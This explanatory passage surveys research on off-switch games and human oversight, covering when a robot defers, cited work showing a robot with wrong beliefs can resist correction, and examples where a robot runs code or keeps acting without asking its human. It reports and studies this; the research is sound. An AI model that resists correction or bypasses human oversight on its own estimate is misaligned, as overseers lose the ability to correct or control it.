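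Asking or intervening can reveal things that watching cannot. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn from experience which option is best, while an observer sees only their choices. Suppose a café makes good coffee 50% of the time, but one customer mistakes a fifth of the good cups for bad ones. To this customer, the coffee seems good 40% of the time. An unbiased customer who learns the same way would behave identically at a café where the coffee is good 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who cannot taste the coffee can do no better than guess which customer is biased.

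An observer with a model of the café would reach a verdict only as reliable as the model. If the rate is 50% in the model but 40% in reality, the observer will conclude that a customer who is right is biased.

The researchers show that deliberate failures can expose one kind of bias. After a run of bad cups, an unbiased customer goes elsewhere, while one with a strong enough confirmation bias explains them away and keeps coming back. The test can't identify a customer who mistakes good cups for bad, because bad cups taste bad to that customer and to an unbiased one. It also requires deliberately failing people, which would be hard to justify on a road.

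### Deferring when each side knows something

Recent versions of the off-switch game make the human more realistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot learn what the human wants from a list of stated preferences, some of them mistaken. They prove that a robot without uncertainty never benefits from deferring to a human who makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked a range of possibilities sometimes did. If asking carries any penalty, a robot without uncertainty does not defer even to a perfectly rational human.

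The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things, including the person's values and how rational they are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about either can still resist correction, even in a framework designed to make it defer.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but gives the human and the robot each information that the other lacks. In one example, the robot has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

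| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the two average 1 point. They average 1.75 if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The robot is therefore right not to defer about old code, even though the human never makes a mistake.

If either the human or the robot knows everything relevant that the other knows, that one can safely make every decision. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make it optimal for the robot to defer less often. Garber and colleagues therefore warn that simple attempts to encourage deference may backfire.

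The robot's model in this game includes the version number, what difference it makes, and the fact that the human can see it, so the robot can calculate when asking is worthwhile. The car without an ambulance detector cannot do this, because its model includes no information that only the owner might have. This is a particular problem when the machine decides whether to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system chooses whether to act or ask while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it, and the human cannot intervene if the system chooses to act. A car that decided this way would see an open road and a large vehicle behind it, estimate that it had nothing to learn from its owner, and keep driving without asking.
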